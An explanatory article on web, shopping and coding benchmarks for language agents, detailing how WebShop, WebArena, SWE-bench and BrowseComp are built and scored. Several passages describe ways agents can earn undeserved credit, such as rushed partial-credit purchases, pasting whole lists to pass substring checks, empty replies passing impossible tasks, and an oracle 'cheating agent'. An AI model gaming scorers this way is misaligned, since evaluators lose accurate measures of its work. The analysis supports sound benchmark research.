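# Web, coding and software-engineering benchmarks for language agents: how they are built, scored and checked

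## What these benchmarks are and why they were proposed

A benchmark for language agents is a set of tasks inside working software, together with a program that checks whether each task was completed. The software might be a copy of an online shop, a command line, or the code repository of a real project. A language model receives an instruction in ordinary language and works on the software step by step. When it stops, the checking program inspects the result and gives a score. From 2022 on, researchers built many such benchmarks, including WebShop (a simulated shop), InterCode (tasks at a command line) and SWE-bench (repairs to real code).

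The benchmarks' designers wanted a middle ground between two older ways of testing an agent, toy games and real work. Toy games are very easy to score, but they don't much resemble real work. Real work is the most realistic test, but it is slow, and somebody has to judge the results.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. To illustrate the terms, suppose someone asks to book a morning flight from Boston to Chicago next Friday for under $300.

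The *language agent* is the system that books the ticket, using a language model that chooses each action and then receives the result. The *environment* is the airline's website, including the rules that determine how it responds. An *observation* is the information the agent can read at a given moment, such as a page of search results, and an *action* is a single step, such as typing a date or clicking a button. An *episode* is one attempt, from the instruction to the final click. The *reward* is the agent's score, which is 1 for the right ticket, 0 for a wrong one or none, and in some benchmarks a fraction for a ticket that meets part of the request.

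The environment is always in some state s. An action a moves it to a new state T(s, a) and earns a reward R(s, a). The agent sees only the current page, not s itself, which here includes the airline's whole database.

Many games give rewards as the player makes progress. *Outcome scoring* gives the whole reward at the end of the episode, based only on the result. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the example of booking a flight. An agent can finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

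### Practical or scalable

Shunyu Yao's doctoral thesis at Princeton University, *Language Agents* (2024), argues for these benchmarks at length. The argument depends on two terms, which Yao defined on the slides for the thesis defence: "practical" means that researchers can build agents for useful tasks, and "scalable" means that data and rewards are easy to collect.

Researchers had mostly had to choose between tasks that were practical and tasks that could supply enough training data. Tasks that involve people, such as conversation, or the physical world, such as controlling a robot, are practical, but collecting interactions and rewards from them is slow, expensive and noisy. This is a serious limit when an agent needs a million episodes to learn. Games and simulations can run continuously on a computer and produce scores automatically, so most reinforcement learning methods were developed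 on them. However, those methods have proved hard to transfer to practical tasks.

Yao's solution was to use software that people already rely on. The web has an enormous number of pages that people wrote for other people, and many chores that most users would gladly hand over, such as filling in the expense-claim form shown on one of the defence slides. Websites are also software, so a researcher can copy one, reset it after each attempt and check the result with a program. Yao calls these tasks "digital automation".

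Parts of the argument appeared earlier in *World of Bits* (2017), where Shi, Karpathy and colleagues argued that simulated games had sped up reinforcement learning but lacked the open-ended realism of material that people make in ordinary life. *World of Bits* also noted that the web is hard to use for experiments because tasks need well-defined rewards and must stay reproducible while the sites keep changing. In 2022 reading notes on the paper, John Yang, who went on to co-write the WebShop paper with Yao, described web tasks as a way to close a gap in both realism and scale.

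Digital environments offer both to a greater extent than games or robots do, but some of the old trade-off remains. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on web agents, sorts web benchmarks by realism, reproducibility and coverage, and finds that they give up one to get another. Sites that researchers host themselves are realistic and stable, but limited in number. Tests on the live web cover far more sites, but their tasks change when a site changes. The lecture slides in Princeton NLP's *Language Agents* (2026) list five requirements for evaluating agents: realism, reproducibility, measurability, scalability and ease of use. A live airline website, for example, is very realistic but makes results hard to reproduce.

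A benchmark can give a company a score the same day, so it doesn't have to wait for customers' reactions to the product. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, says that real users' experience is the ultimate measure of success but that it arrives late.

### Winning a game without reading it

Yao draws on an experiment with text adventures to argue against simply building better games. In a text adventure, the game describes a scene in words and the player types commands. In *Zork I*, the best known of them, one scene is a living room with a large oriental rug, and moving the rug reveals a trap door. Researchers liked these games as tests of language understanding because a player who cannot read would seem to have no chance.

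Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested that assumption in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, using a strong agent of the time, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network. Given an observation o and a list of possible actions, the agent estimates a value Q(o, a) for each action a. This value is roughly the number of points it can expect to collect from then on if it takes that action. A neural network first turns the texts of o and a into vectors. Similar sentences tend to get similar vectors, and so similar estimates.

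The blindfolded version replaces that network with a hash function, which turns any text into an arbitrary-looking number. That number is the seed for a random vector. The living room becomes something like 0x6fc, and "move rug" becomes 0x3a04. The same text always produces the same vector, but changing one word produces an unrelated one. The agent can still recognise a text it has met before, but it has no access to what the words mean.

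Both versions trained on 12 games for 100,000 steps each, with three runs per game. The agent's final score averaged 21% of the maximum with the real text and 25% with hashes.

The four-point lead means little, because nearly all of it comes from one game, *Pentari*, where the hash agent scored 51.9 out of 70 and the ordinary agent 26.5. Over the other eleven games, both average about 20%. When Yao and colleagues let the games' random events vary between episodes, both agents scored around 17%. Surprisingly, taking away all the meaning did not lower the agent's scores. The same change would probably make the games unplayable for a person.

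The set-up explains this result. The agent was trained and scored on the same game, which mostly gave the same response to the same command. The game also listed the commands that would work at every step, which made the task much easier. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which makes about 200 billion possible four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. Given the list, the agent only has to remember which commands scored well in which situations, and arbitrary labels work as well as sentences for this, as long as each label is distinct. Another version of the agent, which saw the real text of the actions but only the name of its current location, scored 12%.

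Knowledge of this sort does not transfer to other games. Yao and colleagues took the text encoders from agents trained on *Zork I* and retrained the rest of each agent on *Zork III*, the most similar game in the collection. The hash agent got no head start, as expected, and the agent trained on real text did even worse. Only a modified agent, also trained to work out which action had led from one scene to the next, benefited from its earlier training. It scored about 1 out of 7, compared with 0.4 for the best agents that had trained from scratch for ten times as long. So reading could help, but the usual training set-up did little to encourage it.

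A year later, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, found a limit to memorising. Their agent, which used both real text and a hash of its wider situation, averaged 36% on six games, but only 21% without the text encoders. They explained that a single hash for the whole situation makes a room with the window ajar look entirely unlike the same room with the window open, so the agent has to learn each from scratch. The 2021 agent had hashed the scene, inventory and location separately, so two situations could still have a part in common. Gu and colleagues concluded that the role of language in these games is not black-or-white.

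Yao's thesis concludes from the 2021 result that progress needs large, open-ended environments, because trial and error or hand-written rules can overfit small, closed, synthetic ones without any open-ended reasoning in language. It accordingly reserves the term "language agent" for systems that reason in natural language to get from observation to action. This definition excludes the agent in the 2021 experiment, although that agent handled only text.

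This goes somewhat further than the evidence. The 2021 paper's remedies still used games, either withholding the list of valid commands or training on one set of games and testing on another. The agent could do without understanding because it replayed the same world many times and chose from a short list of actions. Memorising is much less practical in a shop with a million products, but an agent can still overfit to a large environment if it is trained and tested on the same tasks.

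Text adventures were one of several kinds of small environment in use. MiniWoB, from Shi and colleagues, consists of miniature web pages, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, each with one small task such as ticking boxes or moving a slider. *TextWorld* (2018) introduced software that generates text games to the experimenter's settings. BabyAI is a grid of rooms in which the agent follows instructions such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". These environments were easy to run and control, but Yao criticises all three for having few possible actions, artificial text and short tasks. *WebShop* (2022) adds that MiniWoB does not require long sequences of decisions across several pages, and that it is hard to scale up because it relies on raw clicks and keystrokes. Within a year of MiniWoB's release, the method in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*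 (2018) effectively solved the vast majority of its tasks. The same paper introduced a harder set, MiniWoB++.

### Scoring the outcome and ignoring the process

Moving from games to real software makes scoring harder, because a website has no built-in score like the one in *Zork*. The benchmark's designer has to find a way to tell success from failure thousands of times without checking each attempt by hand.

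In *Research Statement*, a summary of work up to about 2023, Yao identifies this as the main obstacle to earlier web benchmarks. Yao proposes choosing a domain where the outcome is easier to evaluate than the process, and dismisses three other ways of scoring.

One way to score an agent is to record a person doing the task and compare the agent's steps with the recording. This works poorly on the web because there are so many good routes to the same result. One shopper might search for "red wool scarf" and sort by price, while another browses the winter accessories, opens three pages, goes back twice and buys the same scarf. Comparing steps would penalize one of them even though both completed the task. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

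Another option is to have a language model read the record and decide. Yao calls this unreliable without explaining why, but the view was understandable at the time. The judge would have had to follow a long series of pages and clicks and compare it with the instruction, which is close to the ability that the agents lacked.

The last option is to pay people to judge the agent's work. They judge well, but they have to be paid again for every new agent. Human judging is not feasible for training by trial and error, which needs a reward after each of many thousands of episodes.

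Shopping tasks avoid these problems because a program can compare the product in the basket with the features requested in the instruction, however the agent got there. Programming tasks have the same advantage. Developers already write unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check what it does, and a benchmark can use these tests unchanged.

The objection to model judges is now the most dated. Anthropic's January 2026 guide treats them as a normal tool, flexible and able to handle open-ended answers, though their verdicts vary from run to run and developers have to calibrate them against human judges. The guide still considers human judges the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a correct answer in a form the programmer did not expect. The guide also suggests grading parts of the record alongside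 the result, such as how many turns the agent took. Scoring only the result gives an agent that finds the right flight after forty pointless searches the same mark as one that goes straight to it.

### Three claims in one sentence

The research statement describes the new benchmarks as "hard to solve but easy to evaluate and transfer to real-world usage". These are three separate properties, and a benchmark can have any two of them without the third.

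*Zork I* shows that a test can be hard and easy to score without having much practical use. It was still unsolved when Yao finished the thesis in 2024, and its built-in counter works well enough as a scorer, but few people need an agent that can play it.

Of the claims made for a benchmark, the claim that it is difficult goes out of date soonest. In May 2024, the best system on the SWE-bench leaderboard solved 12.5% of the tasks, according to *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* (Konwinski, 2024). In January 2026, Anthropic reported that models had gone from 40% to over 80% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, human-screened set from the same source. The two sets differ, so the figures do not show a single trend, but the Verified tasks can no longer be called hard.

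Konwinski thinks a low score at launch is a good sign. On this view, a good benchmark is like a unit test for a feature that nobody has written yet. It fails at first by design, and the failure shows researchers where to work. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, replies that designers can manufacture a low score. Suppose a model solves 70% of a pool of tasks, and the designer publishes only the 30% it failed. That model then scores 0% at launch. If its failures were pure bad luck, a second model of the same ability would score 70% on the published tasks and look like a breakthrough. Real failures are not pure luck, as shash42 admits, since some tasks are harder than others, but any luck in the selection makes later progress look faster than it is. The argument from shash42 is the stronger one, and a low first score means little until the designer can explain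 why the remaining tasks are hard.

A benchmark can fall short on ease of evaluation even when its scorer runs without errors. Before publishing the smaller SWE-bench Verified set, OpenAI had professional developers review the SWE-bench test set for badly scoped tests and vague task descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one original task as nearly impossible for an agent to pass. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen, but the scorer counted it as a failure.

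Some work can't be scored by a program. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* mentions a colleague who tried giving AI systems parts of his own job, such as analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about the results. Such tasks are hard and close to real use. Benchmarks that require automatic scoring will leave them out, and shash42 warns that what is quick to verify is often a narrow part of the ability a benchmark is named after.

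Transfer is the hardest of the three to define, partly because the word covers two things. Yao mostly means that agents and methods from the benchmark also work elsewhere. Some direct evidence supports this, since agents from WebShop did about as well on amazon.com and ebay.com. Leaderboard readers usually care about the second meaning, whether the agent with the higher score will be more useful to them, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that. *AI Agents That Matter* criticises agent benchmarks for looking only at accuracy and leaving out cost, robustness and how well the results generalise to the real world. If only the outcome is scored, an agent that books the $300 flight but spends $400 on computing gets full marks.

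## Building a simulated shop and scoring a purchase

Yao chose shopping because a program can check what the agent bought. The check requires descriptions of what the customer wanted and what each product offers, in terms the program can compare. WebShop had to supply both for a shop with more than a million products.

In each episode, the agent reads an instruction, such as a request for easy-to-install white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. It has to find a suitable product, select the right options and click "Buy", which ends the episode. The scorer then returns a number between 0 and 1.

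### The shop

The designers copied 1,181,436 product listings from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food. They removed duplicates but did not otherwise edit the listings, so agents have to read the same cluttered titles and descriptions as Amazon's customers. The products have 842,849 different options, such as sizes and colours.

The site has four types of page. The search page has a search bar, and the results page lists ten products at a time. Clicking a product opens its item page, which shows the price and options and links to an item-detail page with a longer description. The agent has only two kinds of action. On the search page it types a query, as in search[red shoes], and on every other page it chooses a button by name, as in choose[size 9]. To try another query, it must first choose "Back to Search".

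WebShop has its own search engine, which uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. The same query always returns the same 50 products in the same order, so researchers can compare agents on equal terms. The engine is also weak enough that an agent usually can't find the right product just by searching for the whole instruction. When the designers tried this, the product appeared in the first ten results only about a third of the time, and more than half the time it was not among the 50 at all.

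### Requests with an answer key

A program can easily read a product's price and options, but the product's other qualities have to be extracted from the seller's text. The designers did this with TF-IDF, a statistic that is high for phrases that are common in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. They applied it to every two-word phrase in the titles and descriptions, read the top 200 phrases for each category and kept those that described something specific. They kept "dry skin", since a cream can be good for dry skin, but rejected "hair color" as too vague. This left 670 *attributes*, about three per product. Only the scorer uses this list, so the agent has to infer the qualities from the ordinary product page.

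The designers then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to write the instructions. Each worker saw a product's title, category, attributes and options, ticked the attributes and options to include, and wrote a request for the product. The guidelines told workers not to copy the whole title. At 15 cents each, the 12,087 instructions cost about $1,800. The ticked attributes and options became the answer key, so nobody had to interpret the written requests. The designers also added a price limit somewhat above the product's price.

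WebShop splits its 12,087 instructions into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. A trained agent is tested on new instructions, but in the same shop it trained in.

### The reward formula

The scorer compares the purchase with the answer key:

r = r_type × (matched attributes + matched options + price met) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

Here "price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit, and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type depends on whether the agent bought the right kind of product. The *task score* is the average reward times 100, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which r is 1.

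One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are "good in rain weather", with "puffy soles", for less than $90. Its answer key has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option ("color: black and blue") and the price limit, so the denominator is 4. Some possible purchases would score as follows.

| Purchase | r_type | Fraction | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement, $80 | 1 | 4/4 | 1 | Yes |
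| Not waterproof, otherwise right | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | No |
| Wrong colour, otherwise right | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | No |
| Right shoe, but $95 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | No |
| Meets every requirement, but doubtful type | 0.5 | 4/4 | 0.5 | No |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 | No |

Every requirement has the same weight, so the agent loses as many points for buying a shoe that isn't waterproof as for buying one that is five dollars too expensive.

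The type factor lowers the score for products that meet the listed requirements but are the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the purchase is in the same broad category as the target product (the one the worker saw), whether it is in the same detailed Amazon category, and how much the nouns in the two titles overlap. It is 0 if the titles share no nouns, and 0.1 if they share some but the overlap is below 0.1.

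The appendix to *WebShop* then gives 0.5 to products that match both categories and have an overlap above 0.2, and 1 to everything else. This must be a misprint, because the target product would get 0.5 and nobody who bought it could succeed. The 0.5 was presumably meant for products that fail all three checks.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) includes the scorer's breakdown of an agent's purchase. The purchase got the full type factor because its category matched, although another type check failed. It met the price limit but had only half the requested attributes and none of the options. The reward was 0.4, which fits a request with two attributes and two options: (1 attribute + 0 options + 1 for price) / 5.

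### What partial credit hides

The designers tested three main agents in 2022. The simplest, the rule baseline, searched for the full text of the instruction and bought the first result without selecting any options. The second learned by imitation from 1,012 recorded human shopping trips. It used two language models, BART to write queries and BERT to choose buttons. The third was the imitation agent, trained further by reinforcement learning to maximize the score from the reward formula. The "experts" in the table are the seven best of the 13 Mechanical Turk workers who qualified for the shopping task.

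| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Average score when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% | 40 |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 43 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 47 |
| Average workers | 75.5 | 50.0% | 51 |
| Expert workers | 82.1 | 59.6% | 56 |

The last column follows from the other two. If 9.6% of the rule baseline's episodes scored 100, the rest must have averaged about 40 to bring the overall score to 45.6. About nine out of ten customers would have received something they didn't ask for, but the baseline still earns partial credit because the first search result usually has some of the right words in its description.

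Reinforcement learning raised the task score by 2.5 points without raising the success rate. It also shortened the average episode from 9.4 pages to fewer than five, and the agent looked at fewer products. Its scores for attributes, type and price rose, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9, compared with 73.9 for the experts. This behavior makes sense under the scoring formula, which gives a fairly high score to a quick purchase of roughly the right product.

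Later agents often fail in the same way. In an example from *HiPlan* (2025), the customer asks for a 6.76 fl oz product, but the agent skips the size options and buys the default. *SkillPyramid* (2026) found agents that followed the steps of searching, browsing and buying correctly but got the wrong size, colour or quantity. Such purchases can still earn points, even though a customer would have to return them.

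Partial credit is still useful when success is rare. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), which tested ways to fix failed episodes, switched its main measure from success to average reward after a trial in which only 7% of runs earned full marks. A difference in success rate would have been hard to detect. Researchers who train agents have often withheld partial credit, which removes the incentive to settle for a near miss. In *Back to the Definition* (2026), the agent gets 10 points for a fully correct purchase and nothing otherwise. *VH-GPO* (2026) also gives no credit for partial matches during training, though it still reports the task score. Success rate is the better measure of whether customers would get what they asked for.

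### Searching or choosing

A wrong purchase can come from a bad search or from a bad choice among good results. To separate the two, the designers built an agent with access to the reward formula and the hidden attributes. Given a query, it opens every product in the results, tries every combination of options and buys whatever scores highest. This takes hundreds or thousands of steps, compared with about 11 for a human expert.

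The cheating agent succeeded on 85.4% of the 500 test tasks when it used the full instruction as its query. The rule baseline uses the same query, and so gets the same search results, but succeeded on only 9.6%. Choosing perfectly therefore raised the success rate by about 76 points. The choice of query mattered much less. The cheating agent's success rate was 84.2% with the imitation agent's queries, 85.6% with the experts' first queries and 87.8% with their last queries.

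The agents' training results are consistent with this. When the designers replaced the learned queries with the plain instruction, the success rate dropped by only about three points. When they removed BERT's language pre-training, so that the model had to learn to choose from scratch, the success rate dropped by nearly two-thirds. Knowledge of language made a large difference in the shop, unlike in the text games that Yao and colleagues had studied a year earlier, where an agent could do without the meaning of the words.

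The cheating agent fails only when none of the 50 results can earn full marks, so its failures come from the search. The query may use different words from the product page, or the right product may rank just outside the top 50. The tasks are rarely impossible, since searching for the target product's name almost always puts it at the top.

The cheating agent earned full marks on 85.4% of tasks, yet when the query is the full instruction, the target product is missing from the results more than half the time. So in roughly a third of the tasks or more, the agent must have earned full marks with a different product. The designers intended to allow this, since many red shirts can satisfy a request for a red shirt. But the scorer could also be accepting products that a customer would not. The experiment can't distinguish acceptable substitutes from scoring errors, because the agent chooses products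 only for their score.

### The same agents on Amazon and eBay

The designers also tested the agents on the real amazon.com and ebay.com, using 100 of the test instructions and no retraining. Scripts converted each live page into WebShop's format and turned the agent's choices back into web addresses. The designers scored the purchases by hand, using the reward formula.

| Shopper | Amazon score | Amazon success | eBay score | eBay success |
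|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.8 | 19% | 31.7 | 7% |
| Imitation | 61.5 | 27% | 58.2 | 21% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 25% | 62.3 | 21% |
| Human workers | 88.2 | 65% | 79.7 | 40% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in the simulation and somewhat worse on eBay, which has a different range of products and sometimes returned no results for a long query. This is good evidence that they had learned more than the quirks of one search engine. They took under 8 seconds per episode on Amazon, compared with 815 seconds for people.

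The evidence that training helps on Amazon is weaker than *WebShop* suggests. The paper describes the margin over the rule baseline as large, which is true of task score, where it is 20 points. But the agent trained with reinforcement learning beat the baseline's success rate by only six points, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. The baseline's success rate doubled when it moved to Amazon, probably because Amazon's search engine is better. A good search engine can leave less for the agent to do, so an improvement in the simulated shop may help less in a real one. On eBay the gap in success rate was 14 points, which is less likely to be chance.

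The test also left out much of what makes real shopping difficult. On the live sites, the agents only searched for products and opened their pages. They selected options and made purchases in the designers' own interface, so they never had to log in, pay or deal with an unexpected pop-up. Even on Amazon, about three in four purchases were wrong in some way.

*ShopGym* (2026) made a similar comparison with a much stronger model, GPT-5, on three real shops and simulated copies of them. The overall success rates were almost identical, at 72.7% on the real shops and 72.4% on the copies, but the rates for individual kinds of task differed more. GPT-5 found the right answer about a shop's returns policy 44% of the time on the real shops and 67% on the copies. There were probably very few of these tasks, but matching averages can hide differences that cancel out.

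### Where the scorer goes wrong

The designers checked the scorer by re-marking 200 purchases, 100 made by average workers and 100 by experts. They used the same formula but accepted synonyms when the exact word was missing from the product's page. For example, a product described as "easy carry" got the mark for "lightweight". If the customer wanted cyan and the worker picked blue, the product got no mark for colour if cyan was available. The average workers' score rose from 74.9 to 76.3, and the experts' from 81.5 to 89.9. *WebShop* concludes that the automatic score is a reasonably close lower bound on real performance.

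The check shows that the scorer rejects some correct purchases, but it provides little evidence about whether the scorer accepts wrong ones. The human markers kept the formula and only loosened the matching, so their marks were very unlikely to come out lower, and they never did. The purchases they marked were also made by people, who have had far less practice than an agent trained on the formula at finding whatever it happens to reward. The correction was six times as large for the experts, which is worrying because the scorer seems to be least accurate for the best shoppers, and the strongest agents have now reached that range.

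Many of the errors come from the mined attributes. A product gets credit for a quality only if the right phrase is on its hidden list, and accepting synonyms raised the experts' attribute score from 78.1 to 88.2. Pictures don't count towards the score. The guidelines for human shoppers give the example of a pair of socks that look blue in the photo but whose text never mentions the colour. They tell workers not to treat the socks as a match for blue socks, though most real customers would trust the photo.

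The type factor has a similar problem, because it compares titles word by word. One worker had to find a lead-free jar candle for under $50 and bought a product listed as "Happy Birthday Candle". The purchase scored 0.03. A score this low is plausible only if the type factor was 0.1, which means the scorer treated a candle as almost the wrong kind of product for a request for a candle. The purchase had other faults, and would have earned about a third of the marks without the type factor.

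Some instructions can also make the target product too easy to find. Options on Amazon can be as unusual as "d17(dedicated right, back)", which very few products will have. An agent can search for that option and find the target while ignoring the rest of the request.

Random prices made the benchmark less reproducible, even though its search engine is fixed. The original code picked some prices and price limits at random each time the shop started, so a purchase could be within budget in one run and over it in the next. *ExpeL* (2023), which tested agents that learn from past attempts, replaced the random prices with averages, and *Repairs for Whom?* fixed the random numbers in advance. Results from papers that did neither are harder to compare.

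### WebShop in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use WebShop widely, mostly to test new training methods on small models. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 85.2% and a task score of 92.9 for a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Without training, the same model succeeds 7.8% of the time. In the same comparison, two much larger models that received only written instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeed 23.7% and 35.9% of the time. Success on WebShop now depends heavily on practice in the shop, so it is a poor guide to a model's general ability.

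The 85.2% and the human experts' 59.6% come from different tests. Chen and colleagues used a catalogue of 1,000 products, as many recent papers do. A single search can show the agent 5% of that catalogue, compared with about 0.004% of the full one. They also used instructions written by a program, which can name the hidden attributes outright, so the agent doesn't have to work out that "good in rain weather" means waterproof. One request in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) asks for men's shirts with "polyester heathers, heathers cotton, cotton heather, needle sleeve", which reads like a list of mined phrases. *Repairs for Whom?* used 100,000 products and human-written instructions. Its seven-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 28 of 100 tasks, but it was a different agent from Chen and colleagues', so the test may not explain the whole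 gap.

Low scores from larger models need to be interpreted as carefully as high scores from trained ones. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 80 tasks with human-written instructions and a limit of 20 steps. It scored 31.1 on average before the researchers let it learn from its failures. The 2022 rule baseline, which buys the first item it finds, scored 45.6. The two were tested on different sets of tasks, but it is hard to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse than the baseline at understanding shopping requests.

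More likely, it often failed to buy anything. An agent that keeps looking for a better product until it runs out of steps scores zero, while a careless purchase usually scores some points. The failed episodes of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only about 10 points, compared with 40 for the rule baseline, which suggests that many of them also ended without a purchase. A higher step limit, or a warning that time is running out, might change these results considerably.

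Small differences between training methods are also hard to interpret. GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that many papers use as a baseline, has a success rate with Qwen2.5-7B of 72.8% in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), 77.6% in *BLPO* (2026) and 78.4% in Chen and colleagues' table. This 5.6-point spread is almost as large as the 6.8-point lead of Chen and colleagues' method over GiGPO.

The papers also use different test conditions. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses 500 tasks and allows 30 actions, while *Depth Before Breadth* stops after 15 turns. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests on 128 tasks and *G-Skill* (2026) on 64. With 64 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points. *TSBPO* (2026) tests more thoroughly, making six attempts at each of 500 tasks in the 1,000-product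 shop. Its agent succeeded in 81.1% of the attempts, and at least once on 87.4% of the tasks. It failed all six attempts at the other 63 tasks, so most of its failures were probably not due to chance.

Researchers also use WebShop to study parts of an agent other than its training. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*, used it to test a memory of past attempts, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by 20 points over a standard method without one. *HarnessX* (2026) uses it as one of five benchmarks for a system that automatically rewrites the software around a model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details such as colour and material from some instructions to test whether the agent notices and asks for them. The original benchmark gave agents no way to ask, but in this version an agent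 that asks receives the full request and continues shopping.

Newer shopping benchmarks show the same gap between a roughly suitable purchase and a correct one. In *ShoppingBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 failed most often because of missing or mismatched product attributes. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 61% on the most lenient measure but 32% on full success. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored below 35% on full success.

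## Scoring open-ended tasks on websites

WebShop can score every episode with one formula because every successful episode ends in a purchase. Tasks on other websites end in many different ways. One user wants to know when they last bought shampoo, and another wants to delete a scammer's reviews. The designer has to write a separate check for each task, which can use the agent's answer or the state of the website afterwards. If neither is enough, an *LLM judge* (a language model used as a scorer) can review the record of the whole episode.

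*WebArena* scores tasks mostly by checking the agent's answers and the state of the websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site for sharing code, and the software that a shop owner uses to manage an online store. They chose these after going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They also added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Researchers who use the benchmark run everything on their own computers and can reset the sites to the same starting state with a script.

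The benchmark has 812 tasks, made from 241 templates by filling in different details. Five computer science students tried 170 of the tasks and completed 78%, taking just under two minutes each. The best GPT-4 agent at the time completed 14% of the full set.

### Matching a short answer

When a task asks for information, WebArena compares the agent's reply with an answer key, using one of three rules.

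| Rule | Task | The reply passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | It is "Samantha Jones" |
| Must include | Find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | It contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match | Compare walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh | GPT-4 decides that it means the same as "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |

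Working out the answer key takes the most effort. Two people answered each question, and a third decided when they disagreed. Once the key exists, the first two rules take almost no computation, and the fuzzy match needs only a short call to a model.

Exact matching tends to produce *false rejects*, which are right answers scored as wrong. For example, an agent that correctly identifies the customer as Samantha Jones but replies in a full sentence is scored as wrong because its reply is not identical to the key.

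Looking for a phrase inside the reply avoids this problem but produces *false accepts*, wrong answers scored as right. An agent could pass without finding the answer by pasting in the entire customer list, which includes Sean Miller and his email address.

The fuzzy match handles wording better, and Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4 nearly perfect at it. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it failed. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the answer key had 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53. The judging model accepted this answer, presumably without adding up the numbers.

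WebArena also includes impossible requests. For example, the shop doesn't publish a phone number, so an agent asked for one should reply that it isn't available. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and Zhou and colleagues' published success rates imply that there are 36 of them. Zhu and colleagues found that the LLM judge also accepts an empty reply, so an agent that never answers could pass up to 36 of the 812 tasks, or 4.4%.

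The scoring of impossible tasks had a large effect on early agents' results, because those agents passed so few of the other tasks. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it passed 95 tasks, 28 of them impossible. It also gave up on 55% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4%.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults overstate performance on WebArena by 1.4% to 5.2%. In their introduction, they attribute the higher figure to string matching, but in their detailed findings they also include the LLM judge, so loose matching is probably not the whole cause.

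Matching answers against a key works better when the designer can choose questions to suit it. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 research questions, all hard to answer but quick to check. A question might give several obscure clues about a short-lived television series and ask for a character's name. Finding the name could take hours, but comparing it with the key takes a few seconds.

According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote BrowseComp's questions, and its designers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. Scores at launch were therefore low partly because of how the questions were selected. shash42 raised the same objection about other benchmarks.

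Checking BrowseComp answers takes so little computation that *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a model with only nine billion parameters to do it. Running the agents takes much more, because each question can require many searches. *BrowseMaster* tested its agent on a random 200 questions because of limits on its search service, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* cut the set to 120. The typical scoring error also differs from WebArena's. If a second person or programme fits all the clues, an agent can give that correct answer and be marked wrong because the question's writer didn't know about it.

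BrowseComp only tests whether an agent can find information, so an agent that answers every question correctly might still be unable to fill in a form.

### Checking what the agent changed

For tasks that change something on a website, WebArena runs a small program after the episode. One task is to post a question on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the address of the newest post, opens it and reads the text. The agent passes if the address contains "/f/nyc", the path of the New York section, and the text contains "a car in NYC".

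Writing these programs takes more work than preparing an answer key. Three of the designers who knew JavaScript wrote them, and they had to carry out each task themselves to see what it changed. Each program accepts almost any wording but checks only the places where its author expected a change, so an agent that first posted the same question in four other sections of the forum would still pass.

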